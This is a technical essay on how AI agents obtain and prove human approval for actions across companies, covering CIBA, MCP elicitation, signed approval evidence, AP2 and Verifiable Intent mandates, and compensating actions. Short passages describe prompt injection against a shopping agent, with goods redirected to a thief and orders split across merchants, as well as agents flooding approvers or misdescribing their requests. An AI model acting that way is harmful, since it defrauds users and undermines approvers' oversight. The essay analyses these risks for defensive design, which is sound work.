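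According to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, a portal that polls for the finance lead's decision gets a "pending" error until the lead decides. The purchasing agent could send the request instead, but then the answer would pass through the agent. The supplier must first register its portal with the manufacturer's identity provider, so CIBA suits companies that already deal with each other.

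The finance lead may see very little on the phone. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires each CIBA request to include a readable statement of its purpose. "Approve a $21,300 rush order" would meet that requirement without mentioning the stopped line or the other customer. If the finance lead doesn't respond, the request expires, and a portal that polls again gets an error. A portal that waits for a ping may never receive one, so the portal needs its own timer. In *error in FAPI-CIBA certification tests*, a developer who had written certification tests for CIBA concluded that they had probably been wrong to expect a ping when a request expires.

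The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles requests for user input differently, through a feature called elicitation. The supplier's MCP server sends a question to the app that runs the manufacturer's agent, and the app shows it to whoever is using the agent, who may be a purchasing clerk with no power to approve the order. In form mode, the app displays the server's text and collects the answer. In URL mode, it sends the user to a web page, so what they enter doesn't pass through the app.

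*Approve What, Exactly?* tested form mode in MCP's Python software and found that misleading text from a server reached the app unchanged. The user's answer also wasn't tied to a particular action. MCP's specification already directs sensitive requests to URL mode.

Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that hand tasks to one another, lets the receiving agent pause a task when it needs more input or authentication. The supplier's agent could pause the order until it receives the finance lead's approval. The manufacturer's agent would receive the paused status, but the manufacturer would still have to find the finance lead and request the approval.

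| | CIBA | MCP elicitation | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contacts whom | The service contacts the approver's identity provider, which contacts the approver | The server contacts the agent's app, which asks its user | The receiving agent tells the requesting agent, whose company must find an approver |
| What the approver sees | A short message from the service | The server's text, or a web page | Whatever the requesting agent's company displays |
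| If nobody answers | The request expires | The server's software has to set a time limit | The task stays paused until one of the companies ends it |

CIBA is the best of the three for reaching the finance lead because the manufacturer's identity provider can already identify and contact them.

### How many requests one person can review

If the finance lead receives 120 requests a day and spends four minutes on each, reviewing them takes eight hours. That leaves no time to ask the supplier a question or do other work.

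Delays begin well before the day is full, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary around the average, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

W = s·ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the day the approver spends reviewing. With 60 requests a day, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is four minutes. With 90 requests, ρ is 0.75 and the wait is 12 minutes. At that level, about 39% of requests would take more than 15 minutes from arrival to decision, so many approvals would arrive too late with a 15-minute expiry time.

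Two approvers sharing one queue could handle all 120 requests with an average wait of about 80 seconds. Each would spend half the day reviewing. This works only if both know enough to decide, but the supplier may have only one manager who understands the reservations.

A faulty or hostile agent can fill an approver's queue by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* examined seven toolkits for building agents and found that none limited how many approval requests an agent could raise in one run. The paper's own design merges identical requests, caps the number waiting and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations, flooding an approver with requests sometimes worked despite these limits.

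### Making the approval rule travel with the authority

Once the finance lead decides, the supplier needs approval evidence, a verifiable record that a particular person approved a particular action. R10, the last of Reece's ten requirements, sets out what this evidence must do. The approver must be an accountable person separate from the agent, and the companies may reach them by any method.

R10 begins with the rule that an action needs approval at all. The rule has to be part of the authority that the manufacturer delegates, and each later step may tighten it but never remove it. The purchasing director could authorise the planning agent to place orders on condition that the finance lead approves any above $20,000. The planning agent could lower that threshold to $10,000 when it passes the job to the ordering agent, but it couldn't raise it or leave it out. If Hᵢ is the set of actions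 that need approval under the rules at step i, then:

H₀ ⊆ H₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Hₙ

This runs in the opposite direction to attenuation, because the set can only grow as authority passes along the delegation chain.

If the ordering agent could drop the rule, the supplier would receive valid authority to buy parts but no sign that a person had to agree. Reece also requires a relying party to refuse an action if it doesn't recognise the approval rule. Otherwise an agent could avoid a new rule by sending its order to a supplier with old software.

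### Identifying the exact action

The evidence must also cover the specific action, including its arguments, the resource it affects and the principal. "The finance lead approved an order" would be too vague, because the agent could attach that statement to any order.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, shows one way to do this. The paper is an Internet-Draft for the EMILIA Protocol, a format for signed approvals. The software writes the proposed action as a structured record, puts the record into a standard form and computes its hash:

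h = SHA-256(C(A))

C puts the record, A, into the standard form so that two computers get the same hash for the same order, even if they write its fields in a different sequence. The finance lead's key then signs a second record containing the hash, the version of the spending policy, the relying party's address and an expiry time.

For the parts order, the action record might contain:

| Field | Approved value |
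|---|---|
| Action | Buy 400 parts |
| Total | $21,300, including the rush fee |
| Supplier | The supplier's account at the manufacturer |
| Delivery address | The factory with the stopped line |
| Principal | The manufacturer's purchasing director |

When the order arrives, the supplier must build its own record of what it is about to ship and hash that record. *OASNT-CAID* (Thallapelly, 2026) forbids the party carrying out an action from using a value supplied by the agent for this step. If the agent supplied both of the descriptions being compared, they would always match. *OASNT-ENFORCE* (Thallapelly, 2026) applies the same idea to a checkpoint in front of a service, which must work from the request it will forward.

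The two companies may describe orders in different formats. *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026) explains that hashes from different formats can't be compared directly when the formats select or write the important fields differently. For example, the manufacturer's total might include the rush fee while the supplier lists it separately. Reece requires the companies to declare how one format maps to the other and to treat a missing or ambiguous mapping as a failed check.

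### Verifying the evidence without calling the manufacturer

Reece requires that the supplier be able to verify the approval when the order arrives, without contacting the manufacturer or the service that collected the approval. CIBA can still obtain the finance lead's decision over a live connection, but the supplier must not depend on that connection when it later decides whether to ship.

Besides the signature, the supplier needs the manufacturer's trust anchor, evidence that the key belongs to the finance lead, and recent revocation information. If any of these is missing or too old, the supplier has to refuse.

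In EMILIA, a signed directory links each approver to a key, and the evidence includes proof that the finance lead's key is in the directory. Schrock warns against letting the company that runs the approval service control this directory. That company could add its own key under the finance lead's name, even though it couldn't forge the finance lead's signature. The manufacturer should therefore sign the directory itself.

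Software can also fail to check that the signing key belongs to the named approver. Thallapelly reports that the reference software for OASNT, another format for signed approvals, once accepted a token that named one person but was signed with another person's key. The token passed every cryptographic check. Thallapelly found the mistake while writing the rules for naming approvers, and the software now rejects such tokens.

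### Using an approval once

The supplier may rely on the finance lead's approval for only one order. If the supplier has two order servers, both could receive the same approval at the same moment, find it unused and ship 400 parts each. To prevent this, the servers have to share a record of used approvals, and check and update it in a single step. If a server can't reach that record, Reece requires it to refuse the order, so the supplier will sometimes reject a good order to avoid shipping twice.

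When the supplier refuses an order, its software must leave the approval unused. Suppose the software marks the approval as used when it verifies the signature, and checks the delivery address only afterwards. If the address is wrong, the supplier ships nothing, but the finance lead has to approve the order again. Someone could use up one approval after another by repeatedly presenting slightly altered orders, and the supplier's log would contain only correct refusals.

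The first version of *OASNT-CAID* allowed this. Schrock noticed the problem in a review, and Thallapelly changed the rule. The supplier can now reserve the approval while it checks the order, then mark the approval as used if it accepts the order or release it if it refuses.

In EMILIA, an approver such as the finance lead signs a refusal just as they would sign an approval, and the refusal permanently ends that request.

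R10 also covers orders with an uncertain outcome. If the connection fails just after the supplier accepts the order, the agent won't know whether the parts are coming. It should find out what happened to the first order, and it mustn't treat the finance lead's approval as permission to order again. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article in Biometric Update by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a simple method. If the agent repeats the request exactly, the receiving system returns the original tracking number without creating another request.

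### The $21,300 approval in use

Suppose the finance lead approves the order at 10:00 and the approval is valid until 10:15. The supplier gives every order its own request number, so it can tell a repeated message from a new order.

| Time | What the agent sends | Supplier's response | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The order with a $3,000 rush fee, for a total of $21,400 | Refuses because the total differs | Unused |
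| 10:04 | The $21,300 order with a different delivery address | Refuses because the address differs | Unused |
| 10:05 | The order exactly as approved | Accepts, but the connection fails before the agent gets the reply | Used |
| 10:06 | The 10:05 message again, with the same request number | Returns the original order number and ships nothing more | Used |
| 10:09 | A new order for another 400 parts at the same price and address | Refuses because the approval has been used | Used |

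The finance lead might well have agreed to pay another $100. But if the supplier could decide which differences were too small to matter, it could add $100 to every order. A manufacturer that wants some flexibility can ask the finance lead to approve a maximum price instead of an exact one.

The attempt at 10:09 is the hardest to catch from the evidence, because the signature is valid, the details match and the approval hasn't expired. Only the supplier's record that it has already used the approval prevents a second delivery. Reece recommends recording whether the evidence was valid separately from whether the supplier accepted the order. Anyone reading the log could then see that the finance lead's approval was genuine both times but the supplier relied on it only once.

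A valid approval also doesn't oblige the supplier to ship. Schrock treats it as evidence that the relying party uses when making its own decision under its current rules. In EMILIA, the finance lead's signature covers a particular version of the spending policy, so the check fails if a different version applies at 10:05.

The supplier's manager still has to approve the release of the reserved parts, and that could take longer than 15 minutes. If the manager agreed at 10:20, the order would fail even though both approvers had said yes. The supplier could avoid this by asking the manager first and holding the parts while the finance lead approves the final price. Asking the manager first also prevents the finance lead from approving a rush fee that the supplier later changes.

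All of this assumes that the agent has no ambient authority, such as the finance lead's login.

### What was signed, displayed and understood

The finance lead's signature can prove that their key signed a record containing $21,300, but not that the figure appeared on their screen or that they understood what they were agreeing to. Reece says that a system may collect evidence about the display. The display studies are a better guide to understanding than any signature.

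A person approving an action with a passkey can sign something other than what the page displays. Passkeys use WebAuthn, a web standard in which a device signs a value that a website sends it. The device doesn't show the user that value, so a dishonest page could display the $21,300 order while asking the finance lead's device to sign a different one. WebAuthn once had extensions for showing transaction details on the device, but browsers didn't implement them. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) attributes this to general-purpose security devices having no screen.

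OASNT uses a phone, which can both display the order and hold the signing key. The phone signs a hash of the action and a hash of the text it displayed, and can add a hash of the exact web request. The supplier recomputes these from its own copy of the order and refuses if any differ. Thallapelly requires the hash of the displayed text because someone could otherwise show the finance lead one order and compute the action's hash from another.

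EMILIA requires the signing software to build its display from the same record it hashes. Evidence about the display is optional unless the relying party demands it. For the most valuable actions, Schrock also requires a second display outside the control of the company running the approval service. For example, the supplier could send the amount and address to the finance lead's phone over a separate connection.

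Neither design can prove what a compromised phone showed. Even on an uncompromised phone, the finance lead might approve without scrolling down to the delivery address.

EMILIA can also include the agent's reason for asking in the record that the approver signs. The agent chooses one of six reasons, such as "irreversibility", "magnitude" or "uncertainty", and can add up to 280 characters of explanation. For the parts order, it would choose "magnitude" and could mention the stopped line. The signature makes it hard for anyone to claim later that the agent gave a different reason. But the reason is only the agent's claim, so the finance lead has to check it elsewhere.

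### How much of R10 works today

Reece's draft includes reports on EMILIA and OASNT from the people who develop them. Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc. reported in July 2026, and Arun Thallapelly of OmniArx reported in August. On their own accounts, the two systems do most of what R10 asks:

| Part of R10 | EMILIA | OASNT |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rule travels with the delegated authority | Partly | No |
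| The evidence covers the exact action | Yes | Yes |
| The relying party can verify it offline | Yes | Yes |
| An approval works only once | Yes | Yes |

Neither OASNT nor EMILIA fully carries the approval rule through the delegation chain. In OASNT, the rule is in the relying party's own settings. The supplier could require evidence from the finance lead for every order above $20,000, but it would have to get that figure from the manufacturer separately and update it when the manufacturer changed it. According to EMILIA's report, the problem is that the formats that carry delegated authority don't yet have a place for the rule.

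Reece infers that the problem lies in those formats, because two independent implementations with different designs stopped at the same point. That is plausible, but the projects are less independent than Reece suggests. Schrock reviewed both Reece's draft and Thallapelly's, and Reece's draft credits both developers with improvements to R10, so it is unsurprising that their systems fit most of the requirement. Reece's draft gives no details of Reece's own implementation.

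Schrock is fairly open that EMILIA has had little outside testing. Its three reference verifiers, written in different programming languages, are all in one code repository. A separately written fourth verifier passed 164 tests in July 2026, but the test set has since grown. The newest part of the draft, which defines the evidence a supplier would check before acting, has one verifier and 27 tests, all from the same project. Mathematical proofs show that an approval can't work twice within the modelled system, but Schrock notes that they don't cover a hacked computer or poor installation by a company.

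### Other ways to tie approval to an action

*Approve What, Exactly?* proposes combining effect binding, which ties the approval to everything the action will do, with trusted rendering, in which software outside the agent's control builds the approval screen. The agent sends its proposed order to a gateway on a separate computer, which stores the order and shows it on the finance lead's phone. The finance lead signs the order's hash with a passkey, and the gateway then carries out the stored order. The agent can't change the address after approval because the gateway doesn't use the agent's copy.

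This protects the manufacturer more directly than it does the supplier. If the manufacturer runs the gateway, the supplier has to trust it or check the finance lead's signature as well. The design can come closer to R10 by instead giving the agent a short-lived token for that one action, which the supplier verifies and accepts only once.

In the paper's simulated attacks, effect binding stopped agents from changing or repeating an action after approval. The trusted screen helped approvers notice when an agent had misdescribed its request, but not if they believed the agent's own explanation over what the rest of the screen showed. Confirming on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, though none of the attacks tampered with that computer's display. The approvers were all simulated people or AI models.

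The paper also examined ten existing toolkits and concluded from reading how they work that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. So a supplier shouldn't assume that a customer's "human approval" feature will produce evidence the supplier can use.

Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes x401, a commercial system from the identity company Proof that lets a website ask for evidence before it accepts an agent's action. The agent shows the action to its user, who approves it with a biometric check. According to Proof, a hardware-protected key then signs evidence that links the user's verified identity to the terms they approved, and the website can verify this itself.

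Proof's identity check could help a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. EMILIA relies on the directory to establish who holds each key, whereas x401 starts with a verified person. But verifying someone's identity doesn't establish that they have authority to spend the manufacturer's money. The agent also presents the action to the user, so a faulty agent could describe it wrongly unless something else controls the display.

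European payment law has required a narrower link for years. Under the EU's rules on strong customer authentication, the code that authorises a remote electronic payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Thallapelly points out that the rules don't define a common format for the resulting evidence, and that most existing systems are proprietary.

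If the manufacturer paid online when it placed the order, these rules would stop its bank from using an approval for $21,300 to pay $21,400, or to pay someone else. They wouldn't catch the changed delivery address, because the amount and the payee would be the same.

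## Approving purchases in advance within set limits

The finance lead could sign a set of limits in the morning and let the purchasing agent buy within them while the lead is in meetings, instead of approving each order as it comes in. Payment companies call these signed limits a mandate. A mandate works like a delegation envelope, but can include only conditions that software can check.

This design is most developed in consumer payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The tickets could sell out before that person answered a request for approval.

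### Approving a purchase or only its limits

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes an immediate mode, in which the user approves an exact purchase, and an autonomous mode, in which the user approves only the limits and the agent buys later. AP2 has equivalent modes.

| | Immediate mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | The exact items, merchant and price | Limits on the items, merchants and price |
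| What the agent does | Passes on the approved purchase | Chooses a purchase and signs it |
| Mastercard's example | Three tennis balls for $5.99 | A racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop |
| How long the user's approval lasts under Verifiable Intent | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |

Immediate mode resembles the finance lead's approval of the $21,300 order because the signature covers one action. According to the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose.

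Autonomous mode is a bigger change because the user approves the purchase before anyone knows which product the agent will choose, who will sell it or what it will cost. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

### The chain of signed records

AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each is "open" while it contains only limits, and the agent later adds a "closed" mandate for the exact purchase. In autonomous mode, the process works like this:

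1. The agent drafts the limits for both open mandates and includes its own public key.
2. A trusted surface, a screen that no AI model controls, shows the limits to the user. Once the user agrees, it signs both mandates.
3. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the exact items and price.
4. The agent puts a hash of that checkout into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both with its private key.
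5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's cards, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and sends the token to its payment processor, which checks the payment mandates again.
7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's private key. The shared hash also prevents anyone from attaching the payment to a different checkout.

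AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to sign in step 2. The user signs with a key that an outside issuer vouches for. The company signs after the user consents on the company's own screen, so the merchant has to take the company's word that the user agreed. The company must keep its signing key away from the agent.

In Verifiable Intent, a credential provider signs a record that links a key on the user's device to the user's card. This record lasts about a year. The device then signs the limits and the agent's public key. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, the user must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything. After choosing a purchase, the agent signs one record for the payment network and another for the merchant. Both last about five minutes and contain the same hash.

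#### The available limits

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the price, payee, payment method and payment date. For repeat purchases, it adds limits on how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend in total.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on merchants and items. The user approves a list of item numbers and a quantity for each requirement, and an order meets the item limit only if:

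F = Σqᵢ = Σcⱼ

Here qᵢ is the quantity specified in requirement i, cⱼ is the quantity of item j in the order, and F is the largest number of items that software can match to the requirements without counting anything twice. If the mandate requires one jacket and the order contains a jacket and a pair of socks, F and the total quantity required are both 1 but the total quantity ordered is 2, so the merchant must refuse the order.

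Anyone can define further kinds of limit, but a company that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed.

### What each company checks and sees

| Company | What it sees in autonomous mode | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The exact order, and the parts of the merchant and item lists that apply to it | That the user permitted this merchant and these items, and that the order hasn't changed |
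| Credential provider | The price, merchant, card and payment limits | That the payment is within the limits |
| Payment network, if involved | The same payment details | The same limits |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token and payment mandates | That the token is for this order |
| Card issuer | The card transaction, possibly with a sign that an agent is involved or the payment mandate itself | Whether to approve the payment |

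The merchant doesn't normally see the price limit, so it can't raise its price to match. Selective disclosure also hides the names of the other permitted merchants. But AP2 lets one company perform several roles, and a merchant that processes its own payments would see the limit.

The credential provider sees the price but not the items, so it can't tell whether the agent is buying a jacket or a tent. It has to rely on the merchant to check the items, even though the merchant profits from the sale.

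AP2 doesn't set rules for how the card issuer should check a mandate. The issuer can use its existing methods, including asking the cardholder to confirm the payment. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that Verifiable Intent would let issuers check the evidence of the user's approval themselves.

### Buying a jacket for Saturday

Suppose a shopper needs a waterproof jacket for a hike on Saturday. At 6 p.m. on Wednesday, they give their agent 48 hours to buy one from merchant A or merchant B for no more than $150. The agent lists the item numbers of three jackets that look suitable, and the shopper signs the limits.

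AP2's price limit is in whole cents, so $150 is written as 15000. The short example in the documentation is confusing because it sets a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that format and wrote 150.00 could set a limit of $1.50.

The 48-hour window needs two settings. An expiry time on the mandates stops the agent from using them after 6 p.m. on Friday, and a limit on the payment date stops it from using them earlier to schedule a payment for after that time.

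The table shows three purchases the agent might attempt.

| Attempted purchase | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday: a listed jacket from A for $129, with next-day delivery included | Passes | Passes | The jacket arrives on Friday |
| Thursday: a listed jacket from B for $142 plus $12 delivery | Would pass | Fails because the total is $154 | The merchant gets no payment token |
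| Friday morning: a listed jacket from B for $118, with delivery on Tuesday | Passes | Passes | The jacket arrives after the hike |

After the $154 purchase fails, the credential provider sends the agent a signed receipt containing the error. The agent can then try to buy another jacket under the same limits, or ask the shopper to approve the $154 purchase directly.

The Friday purchase meets every limit but is useless for the hike. None of AP2's standard limits covers the delivery date. A developer could add a delivery-date limit, but a merchant whose software didn't recognise it would have to refuse the order.

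A delivery deadline wouldn't help if the agent listed the wrong jacket. The shopper might want a jacket that can withstand a day of heavy rain, while the agent has listed a light one described as "waterproof". Because the agent drafts the limits, the shopper signs limits that include its misunderstanding. The shopper has a chance to notice the problem on the trusted surface, but three item numbers and product names may not reveal it.

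#### If someone tricks the agent

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which planted text makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. It therefore treats the agent as a possible attacker and relies on the purchase limits to contain the damage.

AP2's standard limits don't cover the delivery address, so a tricked agent could buy one of the listed jackets and send it to a thief. The merchant's own fraud checks might flag the unfamiliar address, but the mandates wouldn't require the merchant to refuse the order.

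The agent could also buy a jacket from each merchant. Each order would be under $150, but together they could cost nearly $300, and neither merchant would see the other's order. Under AP2, the agent must not use the same open mandate again unless the first attempt is rejected, and ordinary software, not the AI model, should enforce this. The credential provider would see both payment requests and may refuse the second, but AP2 doesn't require it to. Reece's rule for single-use approvals is stricter because the relying party must refuse a repeat.

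### Can limits verify intent?

Bhatia and Neuman think the name "Verifiable Intent" is misleading because "verified" implies that someone could later confirm that a purchase was what the user wanted. They accept that the cryptography is sound and that Verifiable Intent isn't presented as enforcing a user's open-ended instructions.

As with confidence scores, Bhatia and Neuman object that nobody can observe what the shopper had in mind on Wednesday evening. Even the shopper's later opinion may depend on how the purchase turned out. If it rained all Saturday, a shopper who had been happy with a light jacket might decide they had always wanted a heavier one. Bhatia and Neuman worry that the name will lead auditors, regulators and users to think software has solved this problem.

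The specification's main claim is narrower than its name suggests. Mastercard describes cryptographic evidence that an agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user". Software checks the amount, payee and merchant, but treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as informational only. A jacket in the wrong colour or size could therefore pass the checks.

Mastercard's specification presents the system as a response to the problem that nobody can verify that an agent's actions "actually reflect the user's wishes". AP2 describes its limits as a way to verify that a purchase matches the user's intent. In Mastercard's launch announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Signed limits are reasonable evidence that an agent did nothing beyond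 what the user asked, at least for the things they cover, but they can't establish that it did exactly what the user asked.

Bhatia and Neuman are therefore right about the name, although the claims in the technical design are mostly more limited than the name suggests. The name fits immediate mode better because the user has signed the exact purchase, but a signature doesn't prove that the user understood it. "Verifiable limits" would be a more accurate name for autonomous mode.

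### Why payments suit this design

Payments already have standard fields for the amount, currency and payee, and software can easily compare $154 with $150. Card networks also connect shoppers with merchants they may never have dealt with. The shopper's bank knows the shopper, merchant B's payment company knows merchant B, and both follow the network's rules.

Those rules also cover disputes. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies who should bear a loss, but both provide records that a card network could use in its existing procedures. A refund can also fix many bad purchases, although the shopper still wouldn't have a jacket by Saturday.

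For the parts order, the manufacturer could use a mandate to approve purchases in advance, up to $25,000 and from three named suppliers. The $21,300 order would then go through without another request.

The supplier's decision to release reserved stock is much harder to automate this way. Payment mandates have no standard field for "reserved for another customer", and the two companies might disagree about whether a provisional booking counts as a reservation. No existing network connects the companies, has information about both and can stop the transfer of stock. Refunding the manufacturer wouldn't help the customer whose reserved parts had been released.

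Similar problems arise when an agent asks another company to change data. Suppose the manufacturer's agent may correct up to ten delivery addresses in the supplier's system. Software can check that the agent stays within the limit, but that doesn't show whether the new addresses are right. One mistake could send a whole shipment to the wrong factory, and correcting the record afterwards wouldn't bring the goods back.

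AP2 lets people define new kinds of mandate for uses beyond payments. An individual Internet-Draft published through the IETF also proposes a new family of "environment" limits for Verifiable Intent. It sets rules for what belongs in the family but doesn't specify any individual limit in detail. One such limit might be "only if the production line has stopped", but the supplier would still need trustworthy evidence that it had.

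### The move to the FIDO Alliance

In 2026 Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Kaushik describes AP2 as the way companies coordinate a user's permissions, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence of what the user approved. He hopes a common standard will stop companies from building incompatible systems in which consent and limits mean different things.

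Both designs are at an early stage. According to AP2's documentation, which covers version 0.2, two FIDO groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, will develop the specification further. Mastercard's published specification is a version 0.1 draft.

Much of the public support consists of announcements. In March, Fourez promised that Mastercard would add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents, "in the coming months". The announcement included endorsements from Google and payment companies such as Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay, but no figures for completed purchases.

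AP2 also provides working sample shopping agents that developers can try, but they use simulated payment providers, so they aren't evidence of real purchases. Revka, a software package from outside the project, includes Verifiable Intent's record formats, which shows that other developers can build on the design.

Some shops may support AP2 without using it for every sale. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that works with AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that AP2 is active only when both the business and the shopping platform declare support for it. A count of businesses using UCP would therefore overstate the use of AP2.

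ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post, says that a Santander pilot completed in March 2026 was the first live demonstration of the whole process, from a person's authorisation to a payment through Mastercard's network. But on 5 March, Fourez said Verifiable Intent was still to be added to Agent Pay, so the pilot may not have used the published format. Even if it did, a successful payment wouldn't show how often agents buy the wrong thing within their limits.

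## Handling refusals, mistakes and disputes

An agent's task can fail badly even when every check works. In Bhatia and Neuman's rental example, the tenant's assistant pays a holding deposit to take the flat off the market, and the tenant forfeits it if the application falls through. The letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. The tenant's security monitor, which is software outside the AI model, rightly blocks the request and ends the task. The tenant loses the deposit and the flat, and gets a generic error message.

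A person dealing with the agency directly might have lost the deposit too, but unlike the tenant with the monitor, they could have argued, asked for someone senior or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

Blocking the bank history didn't have to end the application, though. The monitor could have held back the documents and asked the tenant what to do. The assistant could also have found out which documents the agency wanted before paying anything.

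### Undoing earlier steps

Database designers have a long-standing method for tasks that fail halfway. In the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987, each step of a task has a compensating action that undoes it or makes up for it. If steps T₁ to Tₖ succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the purchasing agent sets aside $21,300 and books a lorry, and then the supplier refuses the order. The agent cancels the lorry and releases the money.

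SagaLLM, a 2025 system, already uses this pattern for groups of AI agents. According to Bhatia and Neuman, it keeps the compensating actions in the plan for the whole task, which doesn't help an outside agent that has only a token, like the letting agency's. Bhatia and Neuman therefore propose that whoever issues a token should put the compensating action inside it, so that any agent authorised to incur a cost also has the authority and instructions to remedy it. Macaroons and the other main capability tokens don't record compensating actions.

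The agency would have to accept the token's refund rule before taking the deposit. The tenant's side issues the token but the agency has the money, so writing a refund into the token wouldn't make the agency pay it. Bhatia and Neuman leave open who would be legally responsible for the remedy if the agency's agent caused the failure and the tenant's agent had issued the token.

The remedy must still be available after the original permission ends. If the manufacturer revokes its agent's token after a fault, that token may no longer work for cancelling the agent's orders. A separate token that permits only cancellations would avoid this. Companies further along the delegation chain also have to learn that the task has failed, which is difficult if they verify tokens offline.

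Restarting the agent from an earlier point risks duplicating an order. ACRFence, a study of agents restored from saved checkpoints, found that an agent may write a slightly different request the second time (cited in Bhatia and Neuman). A supplier that recognises only exact repeats could treat it as a new order and ship another 400 parts.

### What compensation can't restore

Some steps in the parts order are much easier to undo than others.

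| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside $21,300 | Release the money | Usually nothing |
| Tell the supplier that the line has stopped | Ask the supplier to delete the message | The supplier's staff still know |
| Ship 400 parts | Send them back | Freight costs, lost days and any damage |
| Take parts from another customer's reservation | Restore the reservation | Any production that customer has lost |

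Bhatia and Neuman accept that compensating actions can't reverse some events, such as someone reading an email they shouldn't have or competitors reacting to a market price. They also say that none can return the deposit in their rental example, so their proposal wouldn't solve the problem they start with.

However, a deposit can be returned, unlike a leaked secret. The agreement lets the agency keep the money, but a better one could make the deposit refundable if the agency asks for documents that weren't on its original list.

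For steps that really are irreversible, Bhatia and Neuman think the system should let the user decide before it stops the task. The system would give the user a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what they can't get back. Ordinary audit logs are a poor substitute because companies design them for investigators who may read them months later.

### When mistakes become too cheap

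Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery will weaken the checks before an action. Developers already want to interrupt users less often. If failed orders are cancelled automatically, developers may let the agent guess more, especially when another company pays for the cancellations.

In an invented example, 10% of the manufacturer's unusual orders are wrong, and reviewing every unusual order, at $65 each, would catch all the errors. Undoing a wrong order costs the manufacturer $100 and the supplier $700. A review saves the manufacturer an average of only $10 an order, so the manufacturer stops reviewing them. But a review saves the two companies together an average of $80 an order, which is more than the $65 it costs.

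If the supplier's cost were $300, a review would save the two companies only $40, and they would be right to drop it. Fewer checks are therefore a problem only when the mistakes, including their cost to others, cost more than the checking.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that each compensating action leave a permanent mark on the reputation of the agent that caused the failure, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This could discourage the agent's owner from cancelling a bad order promptly. Charging the manufacturer for the supplier's $700 would more directly address the incentive to take risks. Bhatia and Neuman offer the idea that compensating actions encourage risk-taking as a hypothesis, and the size of the effect is unclear because nobody has measured it in working agent systems. Researchers still dispute whether seat belts similarly encourage people to take more risks on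 the road.

### Ways to avoid having to undo an order

Companies can also delay or reduce a commitment so that there is less to undo.

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The supplier sets parts aside, or the manufacturer sets money aside, before either commits | Nobody else can use the parts or money | The supplier and its other customers, or the manufacturer |
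| Clearance period | The companies agree on a deal that becomes final only after a wait | Delay | The manufacturer, if its line stays down |
| Partial approval | The supplier releases some of the parts now | A second delivery and another decision | Whoever pays for delivery, and both approvers |
| Escalation | Someone with more authority or information decides | Staff time and delay | Both companies, though the manufacturer loses more from delay |

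A hold of a few minutes does little harm and gives both approvers time to decide. The supplier could lose a sale if the hold lasts several days, and a dishonest buyer could use a hold that long to keep parts from a competitor. The supplier can limit these risks by setting an expiry time or charging for longer holds.

A clearance period is expensive in an emergency. If the stopped line costs $50,000 a day, a four-hour wait before shipping costs the manufacturer about $8,300, nearly three times the rush fee. A clearance period makes more sense for a routine order that nobody needs until next month. It doesn't help with disclosed data, because the recipient can read the data immediately.

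Partial approval suits the parts order if 150 parts would restart the line. They would cost $6,900, or $9,800 with the full rush fee, which is within the agent's $20,000 limit. The other customer would keep most of its reservation. The finance lead would still have to approve any later order for the other 250 parts, because the manufacturer counts linked purchases as one.

Escalation works only if someone is available. Bhatia and Neuman point out that designers often assume the user can respond at once, but the user may be asleep or offline. Bhatia and Neuman don't know how to route a decision when the delegation chain is so long that no one person understands all of it.

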